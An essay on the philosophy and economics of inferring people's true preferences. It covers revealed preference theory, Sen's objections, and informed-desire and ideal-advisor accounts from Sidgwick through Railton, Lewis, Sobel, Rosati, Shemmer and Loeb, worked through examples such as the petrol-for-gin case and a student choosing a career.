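# Inferring what people truly want: behaviour, records, and preferences that change with information

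## What it means to know what someone truly wants

A preference is a comparative attitude, such as wanting tea more than coffee. Economists, psychologists and philosophers all work with the idea, as do people who have to act for others, such as doctors, trustees and legislators. Most of them accept that people sometimes make choices based on false beliefs, or say one thing and do another. This is why it is commonly thought that people have true preferences, which their words and actions may not reflect. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about where to look for these preferences. One view is that they already exist, and a careful observer could infer them from purchases, answers, votes and other records. Another is that many of them form only when people learn the relevant facts and think about them.

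The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), gave an example that helps to keep the terms apart. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Does he have a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it? Williams thought it very odd to say that he does, and natural to say that he only thinks he does. Yet if the man drinks it, his wants and beliefs explain the action just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink it, but acts rationally relative to his false belief. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, he has a subjective reason to drink it (one that applies to his circumstances as he understands them) but no objective reason (one that applies to his circumstances as they are).

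Williams's paper is about reasons. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Finlay (2009) ranks it among the most influential and widely discussed papers in ethics, but argues that readers have universally misunderstood its main argument. The discussion below does not depend on that dispute, because the bottle of petrol example raises a simpler question about wanting.

### Kinds of preference

Williams pointed out that the man's desire can be described in two ways. The man wants to drink gin, and this desire does not rest on any mistake. He also wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because he falsely believes it will satisfy his desire for gin.

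The man's choice is his act of picking up the bottle and pouring. A choice is evidence of a preference rather than a preference itself, because different wants can lead to the same action. His revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from what he picks, which here puts the bottle above the jug of water next to it. His stated preference is the ranking he reports when asked, and it depends heavily on the question. He will say yes to both "Would you like a gin and tonic?" and "Would you like some of what is in that bottle?", but he will stand by only one of those answers once he has smelled the contents.

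Suppose a friend warns him. He puts the bottle down and asks whether there is any real gin in the house. He now has a considered preference, one that a person actually holds after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. Suppose instead that nobody warns him, and he drinks. His idealised preference is still to put the bottle down, because he would have done so had he known. An idealised preference is one that a person would hold under specified better conditions, such as full information, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

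Considered and idealised preferences agree in this case, but identifying them requires different evidence. A person forms a considered preference at a particular time and can be asked about it afterwards. An idealised preference is a claim about what the person would want under certain conditions, and the claim is indefinite until someone specifies them: how much information the person has, how vividly it is presented, and how much time there is to think. Several philosophers have nevertheless defined a person's good in terms of idealised preferences.

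Finally, a latent preference is a settled preference that an observer believes the person already has, even though their choices express it imperfectly. The man's aversion to swallowing petrol is a good candidate. He had it before his friend spoke, and the warning only showed him that it applied to the bottle in his hand. Much of the dispute is about whether other preferences are like this one.

### Samuelson's proposal

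In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that did not rely on inner states. Economists had mostly given up the idea that utility was a measurable quantity of satisfaction, but Samuelson complained that even much of the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". An observer can see what shoppers buy but not their preferences. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Revealed Preference*, he therefore aimed to derive the laws of demand from assumptions about prices and quantities alone. The approach came to be called revealed preference theory.

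It works as follows. Prices and income together fix a budget set, which contains every bundle of goods that the consumer can afford. She buys one of these bundles, and the economist says that she has revealed a preference for it over all the others in the set. A condition that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference then connects one purchase with the next. If she buys bundle *a* when she could have afforded a different bundle *b*, she must not buy *b* on another occasion when she could have afforded *a*. In symbols, if she buys *a* at prices *p* and *b* at prices *p′*, then

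*p·b ≤ p·a* implies *p′·a > p′·b*,

where *p·b* is the cost of bundle *b* at prices *p*.

A shopper has £10 to spend, and apples and pears cost £1 each. She buys six apples and four pears, although three apples and seven pears would have cost the same. The following week she buys three apples and seven pears. If apples now cost £2, her new basket costs £13 and the old one would have cost £16. She could not have bought the old basket with what she spent, so her choices are consistent. If pears now cost £2 instead, the new basket costs £17 and the old one would have cost £14. She has then passed over a cheaper basket that her first choice revealed she preferred, which breaks the axiom.

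The theory can therefore be refuted, and economists can derive several general results about demand from the consistency condition. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes the theory as a broad framework containing several sharply different theories. In the version that matters for the question of true wants, choice is the starting point and a preference ordering is only a formal representation of choice behaviour, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. The older theory of utility started with preference and treated choice as following from it.

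### Sen's objection

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) objected to economists treating this representation as an account of what people want. Anyone who picks *x* over *y* has, by definition, revealed a preference for *x*, and economists then define the person's utility as a number that represents this preference. Every consistent chooser therefore appears to maximise his or her own utility, whether that person is a selfless altruist or an egoist. Preferences are supposed to explain behaviour, but they are defined only by that behaviour.

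Sen held that the approach presumes too little, because choices are not the only source of information about preferences and one can also ask people. He held that it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be just one of them. He had already argued this in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* sets out another of his points, that the word "revealed" presupposes an inner state for behaviour to reveal. Whether a given piece of behaviour expresses or conceals that state is then an open empirical question.

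The man who mistakes petrol for gin shows why beliefs matter. An observer who sees him reach for the bottle can infer that he wants gin only by assuming that he believes it contains gin. Without that assumption, wanting petrol would explain the movement equally well.

Motives matter in the same way. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes a person who joins a riot against the government. In one sense he obviously prefers rioting to not rioting, since he chose to riot. But he may not want a change of government, because he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out of it. Even a complete list of the people in the square would not distinguish those who wanted the government to fall from those who were afraid of their neighbours.

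In Sen's best-known example, a guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there were two apples, she would take one. These choices appear to break the weak axiom, because she picks nothing when she could have an apple, and an apple when she could have nothing. But she isn't confused, and anyone who knows about table manners can understand her choices. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something external to them, such as objectives, values or norms.

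A defender of revealed preference can reply that the economist has described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the inconsistency disappears once the list of options distinguishes them. This is correct, but the economist has to know something about the guest's motives to know that this difference matters to her and that, say, the colour of the basket does not. The reply therefore depends on the kind of assumption that Sen said was necessary.

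The shopper who bought the more expensive pears may have just had enough of apples. Sen observed in *Rational Fools* that because people love variety, single purchases are the wrong unit to study, and that the time between purchases makes it hard to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste.

Economists can still use the theory for Samuelson's original purpose. Someone who only needs to forecast how much fruit a town will buy can often ignore motives. The objection applies when someone claims that the ranking derived from choices is what the chooser really wants.

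### Three separate claims

People who say that they know what someone truly wants are usually making three claims together:

- There is a fact about what the person truly wants.
- Existing data are enough to determine that fact.
- The fact has authority over what the person says now.

All of them hold in the petrol case, so easily that nobody would think to separate them. The man does not want to drink petrol. Anyone who hears him ask for gin and knows how people generally feel about petrol can work that out. If a bystander snatches the bottle away, the man will be grateful as soon as he hears why.

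In other cases, there is a truth about someone's idealised preference but not enough data to determine it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. His shopping records show years without pineapple, as would the records of a person who would spit it out. Data can also be insufficient to determine preferences that people already have. According to the Encyclopedia.pub entry on revealed preference, a finite set of choices may be consistent with more than one underlying ordering, so an observer may be unable to identify even a perfectly rational chooser's preferences.

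Evidence of what someone wants, however strong, does not by itself give others the authority to override what he says. Williams mentions a patient who needs a medicine but consistently denies any interest in preserving his health. Williams remarks that we may still say the patient has a reason to take it, with the thought that at some level he must want to be well. Suppose that thought is true and the evidence for it is overwhelming: years of letters, appointments he never missed, his distress the last time he fell ill. The doctor then knows what he truly wants, but he still says no, and in ordinary medical ethics a competent adult's refusal stands. The doctor may argue with him and show him his own letters. To treat him against his word, she would also need a principle about when one person may act on another's wants over that person's objection.

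Saying that the truer preference has authority may mean that it settles what is good for the person, or that other people are entitled to act on it. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. One can grant that her informed preference is the better guide to her good and still deny that her parents may call off the wedding. Philosophers dispute even the claim that informed preferences settle what is good for a person. David Enoch, whom Sobel's paper answers, argues that those who base a person's good on the person's own desires have no adequate rationale for preferring informed desires to actual ones.

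In some cases, there may also be no fact about what a person wants until she deliberates. Williams insisted that we should not think of a person's motives as fixed. He counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, as well as desires. Deliberation can remove motives, as when someone imagines in detail what a hoped-for change would be like and stops wanting it. It can also add them, because imagination creates new possibilities and new desires. Sometimes it makes a vague want definite. A person who wants an entertaining evening, for example, has to decide what would count as one. Before she decides, it may be neither true nor false that she prefers the theatre to a long dinner. If so, no record of her past evenings could contain the answer, however detailed. Her eventual decision may still carry full authority, because a preference does not have to be long-standing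 to deserve respect.

### Evidence for each claim

Whether there is a fact about what someone truly wants is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one about what information and reflection would make a preference the true one. Researchers can repeat a question later and see how often a person's answer matches, or give people the same facts in different orders and see whether they form the same preference. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because people may repeat an answer out of unexamined habit, or give a different one because they reported a settled preference carelessly.

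Whether the available data are enough to infer what someone wants is a more technical question. The relevant evidence includes mathematical proofs, one of which concerns how far behaviour alone can determine what an agent wants. It also includes comparisons between what people buy or click on and what they say they want, and statistical models that estimate what a public would think if it knew more. The most direct check is to make a prediction from a person's records, give the person the relevant information and time to reflect, and then compare what they say with the prediction. Without this check, a researcher may show that a model predicts what people already say but learn little about what they would say after reflection.

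Even when a prediction of what someone wants is accurate, who may act on it and whether they must ask the person first are mainly ethical questions about welfare, consent and the right to make one's own mistakes. The answers also depend on some facts: whether the person understood the information, whether it was accurate, whether anyone pressured them, and whether they later endorse the preference that others ascribed to them.

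## Defining true preferences by what an informed person would want

Thomas Hobbes wrote that a man calls good whatever he desires. If a person's good were whatever they desired, nobody could be wrong to want something for its own sake. Many philosophers who base a person's good on their desires have therefore turned to what the person would desire if better informed. Sobel credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring this approach. Mill held that, morality aside, someone fully acquainted with two options is the competent judge of which is better. In Sobel's view, information is added to give the judge a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone trying to find out which ice cream she likes best cleanses her palate between flavours for the same reason.

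Philosophers since Mill have disagreed about what else the judge needs, and about whose life she should have in mind when she judges.

### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, considered a man who wants champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so foreseeing them weakens his desire too little. Even apart from those effects, the champagne may turn out less pleasant than he expected. Sidgwick concluded that what a person desires is only an apparent good. He suggested that the desirable is what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like, and thought he could get it. He included the second condition because prudent people suppress their desire for things they think are out of reach, such as fine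 weather or great wealth, without thinking these things any less good.

A thing can match the forecast exactly and still be a bad choice because of its consequences. Sidgwick therefore separately defined a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek on the whole if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in his imagination.

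The word "now" in the definition means that the man compares the possible lives before any of them can change him. Never regretting a choice doesn't show that he chose well, because some ways of living change what people want. Sidgwick thought it all the worse for a man to die a contented pig when he might have been something better.

Sidgwick idealised a person's foresight and imagination but left their present tendencies to desire unchanged. The resulting definition of "good" rests only on actual or hypothetical facts, with no hidden value judgement. He called this definition intelligible and admissible but did not adopt it in the end. He thought it more in line with common sense to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they considered only their own existence.

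### Rawls's plan of life

Sidgwick described the result of his thought experiment as a composition of impulsive forces, as if imagined attractions and aversions pushed the man in one direction or another. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described a decision instead. He held that a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose with deliberative rationality. She would reflect carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan, and choose the one that best realised her more fundamental desires. Thinking about whole plans lets her consider how her aims fit together and which to pursue first, neither of which would be settled by the strength of her separate desires.

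Rawls idealised the person's knowledge and the care with which she reasons, but he did not idealise her fundamental desires, however strange. He imagined a gifted man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepted that we might first suspect a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys only this, and cannot feasibly be changed, a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

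A person's fundamental desires may also come from mistakes. A man may want wealth for its own sake because his parents taught him, wrongly, that poor people are always miserable. Richard Brandt proposed a test for such desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In the definition that Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire is rational if it would survive or be produced by "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts.

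In what Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings to mind the available facts that bear on a desire, as vividly as possible and at times when they can make a difference, and then sees whether she still has the desire. Despite the name, this does not require a therapist. Brandt thought that people learn many of their desires by association, so repeated exposure to the facts could undo associations that the facts do not support. For example, he expected the process to weaken desires that people had generalised from a few untypical examples or that early deprivation had exaggerated.

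Brandt's account idealises the person's information, how vividly she considers it, and her logic. It leaves her temperament unchanged, along with any learned likings that the facts cannot change. Brandt wanted to criticise desires without relying on anyone's values, so he also ruled out praise, blame, rewards and the prestige of whoever presents the facts.

One worry is that a desire may survive the process, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to its merit. Suppose a woman wants to give blood, but her desire weakens each time she vividly pictures the needle, until it is gone. Her desire was irrational by Brandt's definition, although she has learned nothing that counts against giving blood. Or suppose a man who was bitten by a dog as a child wants to avoid all dogs. If no facts about friendly dogs can shift his aversion, it is rational by the same definition.

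*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, explains the difficulty by comparing his test with Mill's judges. It considers two readings of the test. On the first, a desire that survives "for whatever reason" is rational because it survived. On the second, a desire survives because it was already rational, and the test only helps to identify it. Brandt cannot adopt the second reading without some other account of what makes a desire rational. The chapter also argues that he confuses conditioning with reasoning, and so has found a way to distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

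Brandt replied to part of this by saying that a fact must affect the desire through its content. If a man recited the multiplication table for several minutes whenever he thought of a martini, he might well lose his taste for martinis, but this would not show that the taste was irrational. Brandt was willing to count desires too deeply rooted to shift as rational, since he was proposing a reformed definition of the word.

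The requirement about content deals with the multiplication table example but not the needle example. The woman loses her desire to give blood because she accurately pictures what it involves. Brandt could say that she should not rely on a desire that accurate pictures destroy. But this will not persuade someone who thinks her squeamishness is the problem, and Brandt cannot agree with that person without bringing in the values he set out to avoid.

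### Harsanyi's manifest and true preferences

Brandt's test applies to one desire at a time, but an economist comparing policies needs each person's ranking of whole outcomes. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, had already defined such a ranking in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). In his terms, a person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions of the moment. Her true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

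Manifest preferences are close to what Samuelson's followers call revealed preferences. Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as what she would want with ideal information, reasoning and mood, but with her tastes unchanged. He believed a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. Distinguishing true from manifest preferences let him admit that people often choose badly without giving anyone else's preferences authority over theirs.

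On Harsanyi's definition, a true preference is an idealised one that the person may never come to have, although the word "true" suggests they already have it. He also left out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up different people's utilities. This is a moral restriction on what society should count, since a fully informed and careful reasoner might still be malicious.

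### Railton's advisor

The man who mistook petrol for gin would have benefited from a label on the bottle, but a fully informed version of him would not need one. So if we ask what the informed man wants for himself, we may get the wrong answer about what is good for the real man.

Peter Railton noticed this problem and asked a different question. In Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*, he imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. This is often called the advice model, because the informed self acts as an ideal advisor to the actual one.

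Anna, a student, is deciding between a career in mathematics and one in philosophy, and could take a trial course in each. Anna-Plus, a fully informed version of Anna, already knows everything the courses would teach her, including whether she would enjoy them, so she has no wish to take either. If what is good for Anna were whatever Anna-Plus wanted for herself, neither the courses nor any other way of learning something would be good for Anna. But Anna-Plus would probably say that, in Anna's place, she would want to take both. Similarly, Anna-Plus might enjoy mathematics that Anna could never follow, but that is no reason for Anna to attempt it.

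Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie would get little enjoyment from clear fluids but would soon feel better after drinking them. He would therefore want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton says that Lonnie has an objective interest in drinking them, and he defines what is good for a person as whatever satisfies such an interest.

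In Railton's view, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because his advisor, Lonnie-Plus, wants him to have them. Lonnie-Plus takes these facts into account, much as a physicist who knows the laws of radioactive decay judges the chance of a decay correctly without determining that chance.

Railton thus idealised the advisor in almost every respect but left the person who gets the advice almost unchanged. Lonnie keeps his tastes, his limited knowledge and his upset stomach, because the advice has to suit someone who has them. In a later version that Loeb (1995) quotes, the advisor has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and makes no errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. Railton did not restrict what an advisor may recommend. He accepted that, given how some people are made, things that are not very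 appetising may be essential to their flourishing. He preferred to call such things morally or aesthetically bad rather than deny that they are good for the person.

### Lewis's desire to desire

Anna-Plus knows so much that Connie Rosati and others doubt whether she would still be Anna. David Lewis's account requires much less knowledge. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he began with a schematic definition, on which something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then had to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

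Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may want the drug and hate himself for wanting it, so he desires the drug but does not value it. The ideal conditions for judging whether something is a value are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether friendship is a value, for example, we imagine having it and lacking it as fully and accurately as we can, and then see whether we want to desire it. Lewis argued that people already do this when they are unsure whether something is worth wanting.

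This account idealises only the person's imagination. She needs no special skill in logic or knowledge of unrelated matters, and she keeps her existing dispositions to desire. In Lewis's definition, "we" means the speaker and people with the same dispositions, so the definition does not guarantee that everyone shares the same values. Smith (1989), in the same symposium, hoped for moral reasons that would convince rational creatures simply because they are rational.

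Lewis and Railton both consider desires about desires, but Railton considers what Anna-Plus would want Anna to want, while Lewis considers what Anna herself would want to want once she had imagined the thing well enough. Lewis was also defining value in general rather than what is good for a particular person, so his definition needs adapting before it can guide Anna's choice of career.

### One choice of career

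Railton mentions a student who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician, takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. With some detail added to the example, the three philosophers could give this student different advice.

Suppose Anna has offers to do a doctorate in mathematics and in philosophy, and intends to choose mathematics. She enjoys proofs, but most of all she wants people to think she is clever. She has wanted this since school, where her teachers praised her for mathematics and for little else. She doesn't yet know that as a mathematician she would be admired, but would find the work lonely and seldom be happy. She also doesn't know that as a philosopher she would impress fewer people, but would enjoy the company and, within a few years, stop caring much about being admired.

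Brandt would have her go over these facts, including that she got the desire for admiration from her teachers, until she could picture them vividly. If she wants admiration as much as ever after the hundredth time, the desire is rational. If it still outweighs everything else she wants, her choice of mathematics is rational too.

Railton would consult Anna-Plus, who knows that Anna's desire for admiration would fade if she took up philosophy. Railton expects that an advisor will usually want what serves the person's well-being. Anna-Plus would then probably want Anna to choose philosophy and to want it too. This could be so even if Anna, knowing all the same facts, still preferred mathematics.

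Lewis would ask Anna to imagine being admired, as fully as she can. Suppose she finds that she would enjoy it but wishes she did not care about it. Then she imagines spending years on a proof that hardly anyone will read, and is glad to be someone who wants to do that. For people disposed as she is, doing mathematics is a value but being admired is not. Philosophy may well be a value too. Anna learns that she would rather not have her strongest motive, but Lewis's definition alone does not rank the two careers for her.

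The three can also agree. If knowing how quickly the desire for admiration would fade were enough to weaken it, Brandt would favour philosophy too. His verdict depends on how Anna's desires respond to the facts, and it may be that nobody, including Anna, can tell how they will respond until she has tried.

### The evidence each definition requires

A list of Anna's past choices would not be enough to apply any of these definitions. Sidgwick's and Rawls's require knowing both what she now wants and what each life open to her would be like. Her records might show some of her desires, but they would contain nothing about the decade she would have spent as a philosopher. The experience of similar people who became philosophers might be a guide.

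Brandt's definition is almost a plan for an experiment. A researcher would measure how much Anna wants something, present the facts to her vividly on several occasions, and measure again. But she can never go through all the available facts, so someone has to select them. Applying Harsanyi's definition would require evidence of what she believed, how she reasoned and what mood she was in each time she chose, and a judgment about which choices were mistakes. Applying Lewis's would mean asking her to do the imagining and then report whether she wants to have the resulting desire. A record of purchases would show that the addict buys the drug but not that he hates wanting it, though his diary might.

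Railton's account is the most favourable to learning a person's good from data, because facts about the person and the circumstances determine it. A doctor who tests Lonnie for dehydration can find out that he needs clear fluids without asking what he wants. Lonnie can also learn to want them by accident. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys a bottle of 7-Up because the familiar sign attracts him. He feels better and buys more, and after several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever knowing why. Railton thought that people often learn their interests by this kind of trial and error. If so, their later choices are better evidence of what is good for them than their earlier ones. He also expected people with similar personal and social characteristics to have similar values, which would make other people's records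 useful. But he expected individuals, as a rule, to judge their own interests better than third parties do. He offered these as predictions that fit widely held views, and did not claim to have shown that they are correct.

Careers are harder to judge than drinks because Anna cannot try each career several times. A researcher also cannot simply inform her and see what she wants. Railton warned that giving people the knowledge they need to identify their interests may change the psychology the researcher is trying to measure, and that merely asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers.

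Railton did suggest a way to estimate what a fully informed person would want. We often know how a small change in belief would change someone's desires. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting to act on his craving for milk if he learned what the milk would do to him. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so we could estimate the effect of each in turn until the person knew everything. Railton acknowledged that this depends on "a big 'if'", that the order in which the person learns the facts makes no difference in the end. Suppose Anna would choose mathematics if she heard about the loneliness first and the admiration second, but philosophy if she heard about them in the opposite order. Then being fully informed would not be enough to determine what she would want.

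## Objections to the fully informed self, and the replies

Railton's method of estimating what a fully informed person would want can work only if one person could eventually hold all the information. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued against basing a person's good on fully informed preferences and called the approach unworkable. Fifteen years later, he used his example of tasting ice cream to defend correcting desires, but he did not claim to have answered his earlier argument. He still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible ones available. But on his own account, the informed self's wishes lose much of their authority if nobody can have an accurate forecast of each option.

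### Knowing a life without living it

Sobel's argument of 1994 can be set out in four steps:

1. A person's good depends on what she would want for herself if she knew what every life open to her would be like.
2. She could know what some of these lives would be like only by living them.
3. Living one of them can leave her unable to experience another as she would otherwise have experienced it.
4. So she could never know what all of them would be like, and her good cannot depend on what she would want if she did.

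Suppose Anna-Plus lives all of Anna's possible lives one after another and remembers each of them. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Anna might have had hers with any of several people, but because Anna-Plus remembers her earlier lives, only one of these kisses can be a first kiss for her. She cannot learn what the others would have been like as first kisses. She also could not learn what it is like to know only one village if she arrived there after forty years of travelling.

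Sobel also considered giving the advisor amnesia. She forgets each life before starting the next, so a first kiss is still new to her, and all her memories return at the end. But she then has to judge the lives from a single point of view. As crazy88 and a co-author explain in a post on the online forum LessWrong, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. A woman who remembers being a devout nun in one life and a cheerful atheist in another may recall the nun's prayers perfectly well but no longer feel what they meant to her. Sobel added that the process might drive the advisor insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her might go insane too.

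One reply is that the judge does not have to be perfect. Gwern, another writer on the forum, reconstructed Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism* and rejected its assumption that the judge must never err. In the discussion, one reader said he could easily tell that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Someone replied that anyone can also tell that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but this does not refute Turing's proof that no general method can tell this for every program. Sobel's argument does not affect many comparisons of lives, but a definition of a person's good must also cover the difficult ones.

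crazy88 and a co-author pointed out that an AI's method for estimating what people value can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

Another reply is that a judge can assess a life without knowing what it is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism* discusses the doctoral thesis of Anton Tupa, who argued that factual knowledge about the life is enough. This has some merit, since a friend who knows what else a man likes to eat may correctly predict that he would love pineapple, though neither of them knows what it would taste like to him. But the friend is predicting how the man would react on tasting it. If that reaction is what makes pineapple good for him, his experience still matters, even though someone else can predict its result.

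Even an advisor with perfect knowledge would see things differently at different times. Anna-Plus might recommend mathematics at thirty and philosophy at sixty. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and combining the two recommendations requires a way to weigh them. crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament, in which versions of the person who have developed along different paths vote and trade with one another. Each member lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia before experiencing another. But no member can then compare her own life with all the others, and someone has to decide who gets a seat. Choosing members at random would produce what they call "a vote by the mad" if most of the person's possible lives would drive her insane.

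Sobel also worries that informed versions of a person might look down on her, and the parliament may not remove this worry. Having lived at a much higher level, they might see her life as someone might see a life with severe brain damage, and think her better off dead even though her life could be well worth living.

None of this matters much when choosing between ice creams, because trying a flavour hardly changes the taster. The difficulty remains for choices that change the person making them, such as Anna's choice of career.

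### Whether the advisor speaks for the person

Rosati (1995) gave ideal advisor accounts their name and raised a different problem. Suppose someone could know everything about Anna's possible lives. Why should Anna care what that person wants? Rosati's reasoning was roughly this:

1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. To appreciate every life open to her, an advisor needs emotional capacities and traits that the person may lack.
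3. The person may therefore not care about what the advisor cares about, or about what the advisor wants for her.
4. So the advisor's wishes do not settle what is good for her.

In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her fully informed self, acting as her advisor, would have to empathize with these friends to grasp how much discomfort this causes them. But if the woman lacks empathy, this advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

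Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows why it is hard to give the advisor more knowledge than the woman while keeping the two alike in other ways. Cathy does not want a cat, because she wrongly believes that she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely and would love to have a cat, but he has never thought of getting one. It seems right to correct Cathy's false belief and to give Dave the information he lacks. But a person may also need to hear some opera before he wants to go to one, and a shy person may have to overcome his shyness before he can enjoy stand-up comedy. Inexperience and shyness then look like further mistakes to correct, so the advisor ends up with new experiences and a new personality.

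Noggle then asks which personality is the correct one. If he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want an MBA. We can judge whether a belief is correct by a neutral test, whether it is true, but there seems to be no such test for personality traits unless we already know what would make his life go well.

Rosati also argued that a fully informed advisor may be impossible. Norlin illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

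Critics have also questioned the requirement that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments that Rosati gave for such a requirement and concluded that none succeeds. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, treated a person's ideals as part of her motivation. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, an advisor who wants her to think of her friends appeals to something she cares about, but this will not help if she has no such ideal.

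Sobel thinks that people are rarely as suspicious of their better-informed selves as Rosati's argument requires. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to avoid asking because the resulting desires seemed alien. Rosati herself allowed that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes her as saying that we can give the advisor's reactions authority if they address the concerns that made us seek such a point of view.

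The more a person's fully informed self has to change in order to understand an option, the weaker its claim to speak for the actual person. A visitor who takes a local's advice about dinner need not also take it about religion. There is no obvious point at which an advisor becomes too different from the person she advises.

### Giving the advisor less information

Murphy suggested that a theory that requires less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin proposed defining a fully informed person as one who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such an account, since she spoke of conditions in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

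An advisor of this kind is recognisably the same person, but what she knows depends on when she lives. Loeb objected, in a passage Gwern quotes, that limiting the relevant information to the science of a person's day would make her good implausibly relative to her time. Suppose a man smoked before anyone knew that smoking caused cancer, and informed himself as well as he could. On the modest definition, smoking may have been good for him. It seems better to say that it was always bad for him, although he could not have known.

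Shemmer limits what the advisor may recommend instead of what she may know. He points out that an advisor must get from what she wants for herself to what she wants for the actual person. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this reveals John's goals rather than the neighbour's good. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is meant to define.

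Shemmer therefore requires the advice to be reasonable. An advisor may want a person to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it once he learns that she wants him to. He, or someone he has good reason to trust, must be able to see the justification. Shemmer argues that the justification must rest on the person's existing goals, or goals he ought to have, and on information that others could in principle check. The warning about petrol easily meets this requirement, because the man wants to stay alive and anyone can test what is in the bottle.

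Advice about new experiences fails this test because nothing the person could check beforehand would justify it. In one of Shemmer's examples, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see a Bond film. It is a good one, but he has a terrible time and wishes he had seen a drama. His advisor knew beforehand that he would have loved the drama, but the man could only have confirmed that he wanted a good action film and that the Bond film was one. Shemmer concludes that even the best version of Railton's account does not match our ordinary judgements about well-being, so we must either reject the account or revise those judgements.

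Shemmer may be too strict about what counts as evidence. The man could check whether people whose tastes have matched his for years hated the film. He presumably also wants to enjoy his evening, so the advice would be relevant to a goal he already has. Shemmer replies that a desire theory cannot appeal to pleasure here because it is supposed to explain what pleasure is. This is a problem only for desire theorists who want to explain pleasure in terms of desire.

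Shemmer's restriction would also make it easier to learn someone's true preferences from data, because an observer would need to know only the person's goals and the publicly available facts about how to achieve them. But the restriction does this by excluding many cases in which people discover that they like something new.

### Loeb's two demands

Loeb thought that full-information theories attract people because they seem to satisfy two intuitions at once. The first is that a person's good must be connected with her motives. The second is that she can be mistaken about what is good for her, and that knowing more puts her in a better position to judge. He argued that no single theory can adequately accommodate both, because any theory that fully satisfies one gives up part of the other. He also held that a theory must satisfy both to keep its appeal, so his argument implies that full-information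 theories are less appealing than they seem.

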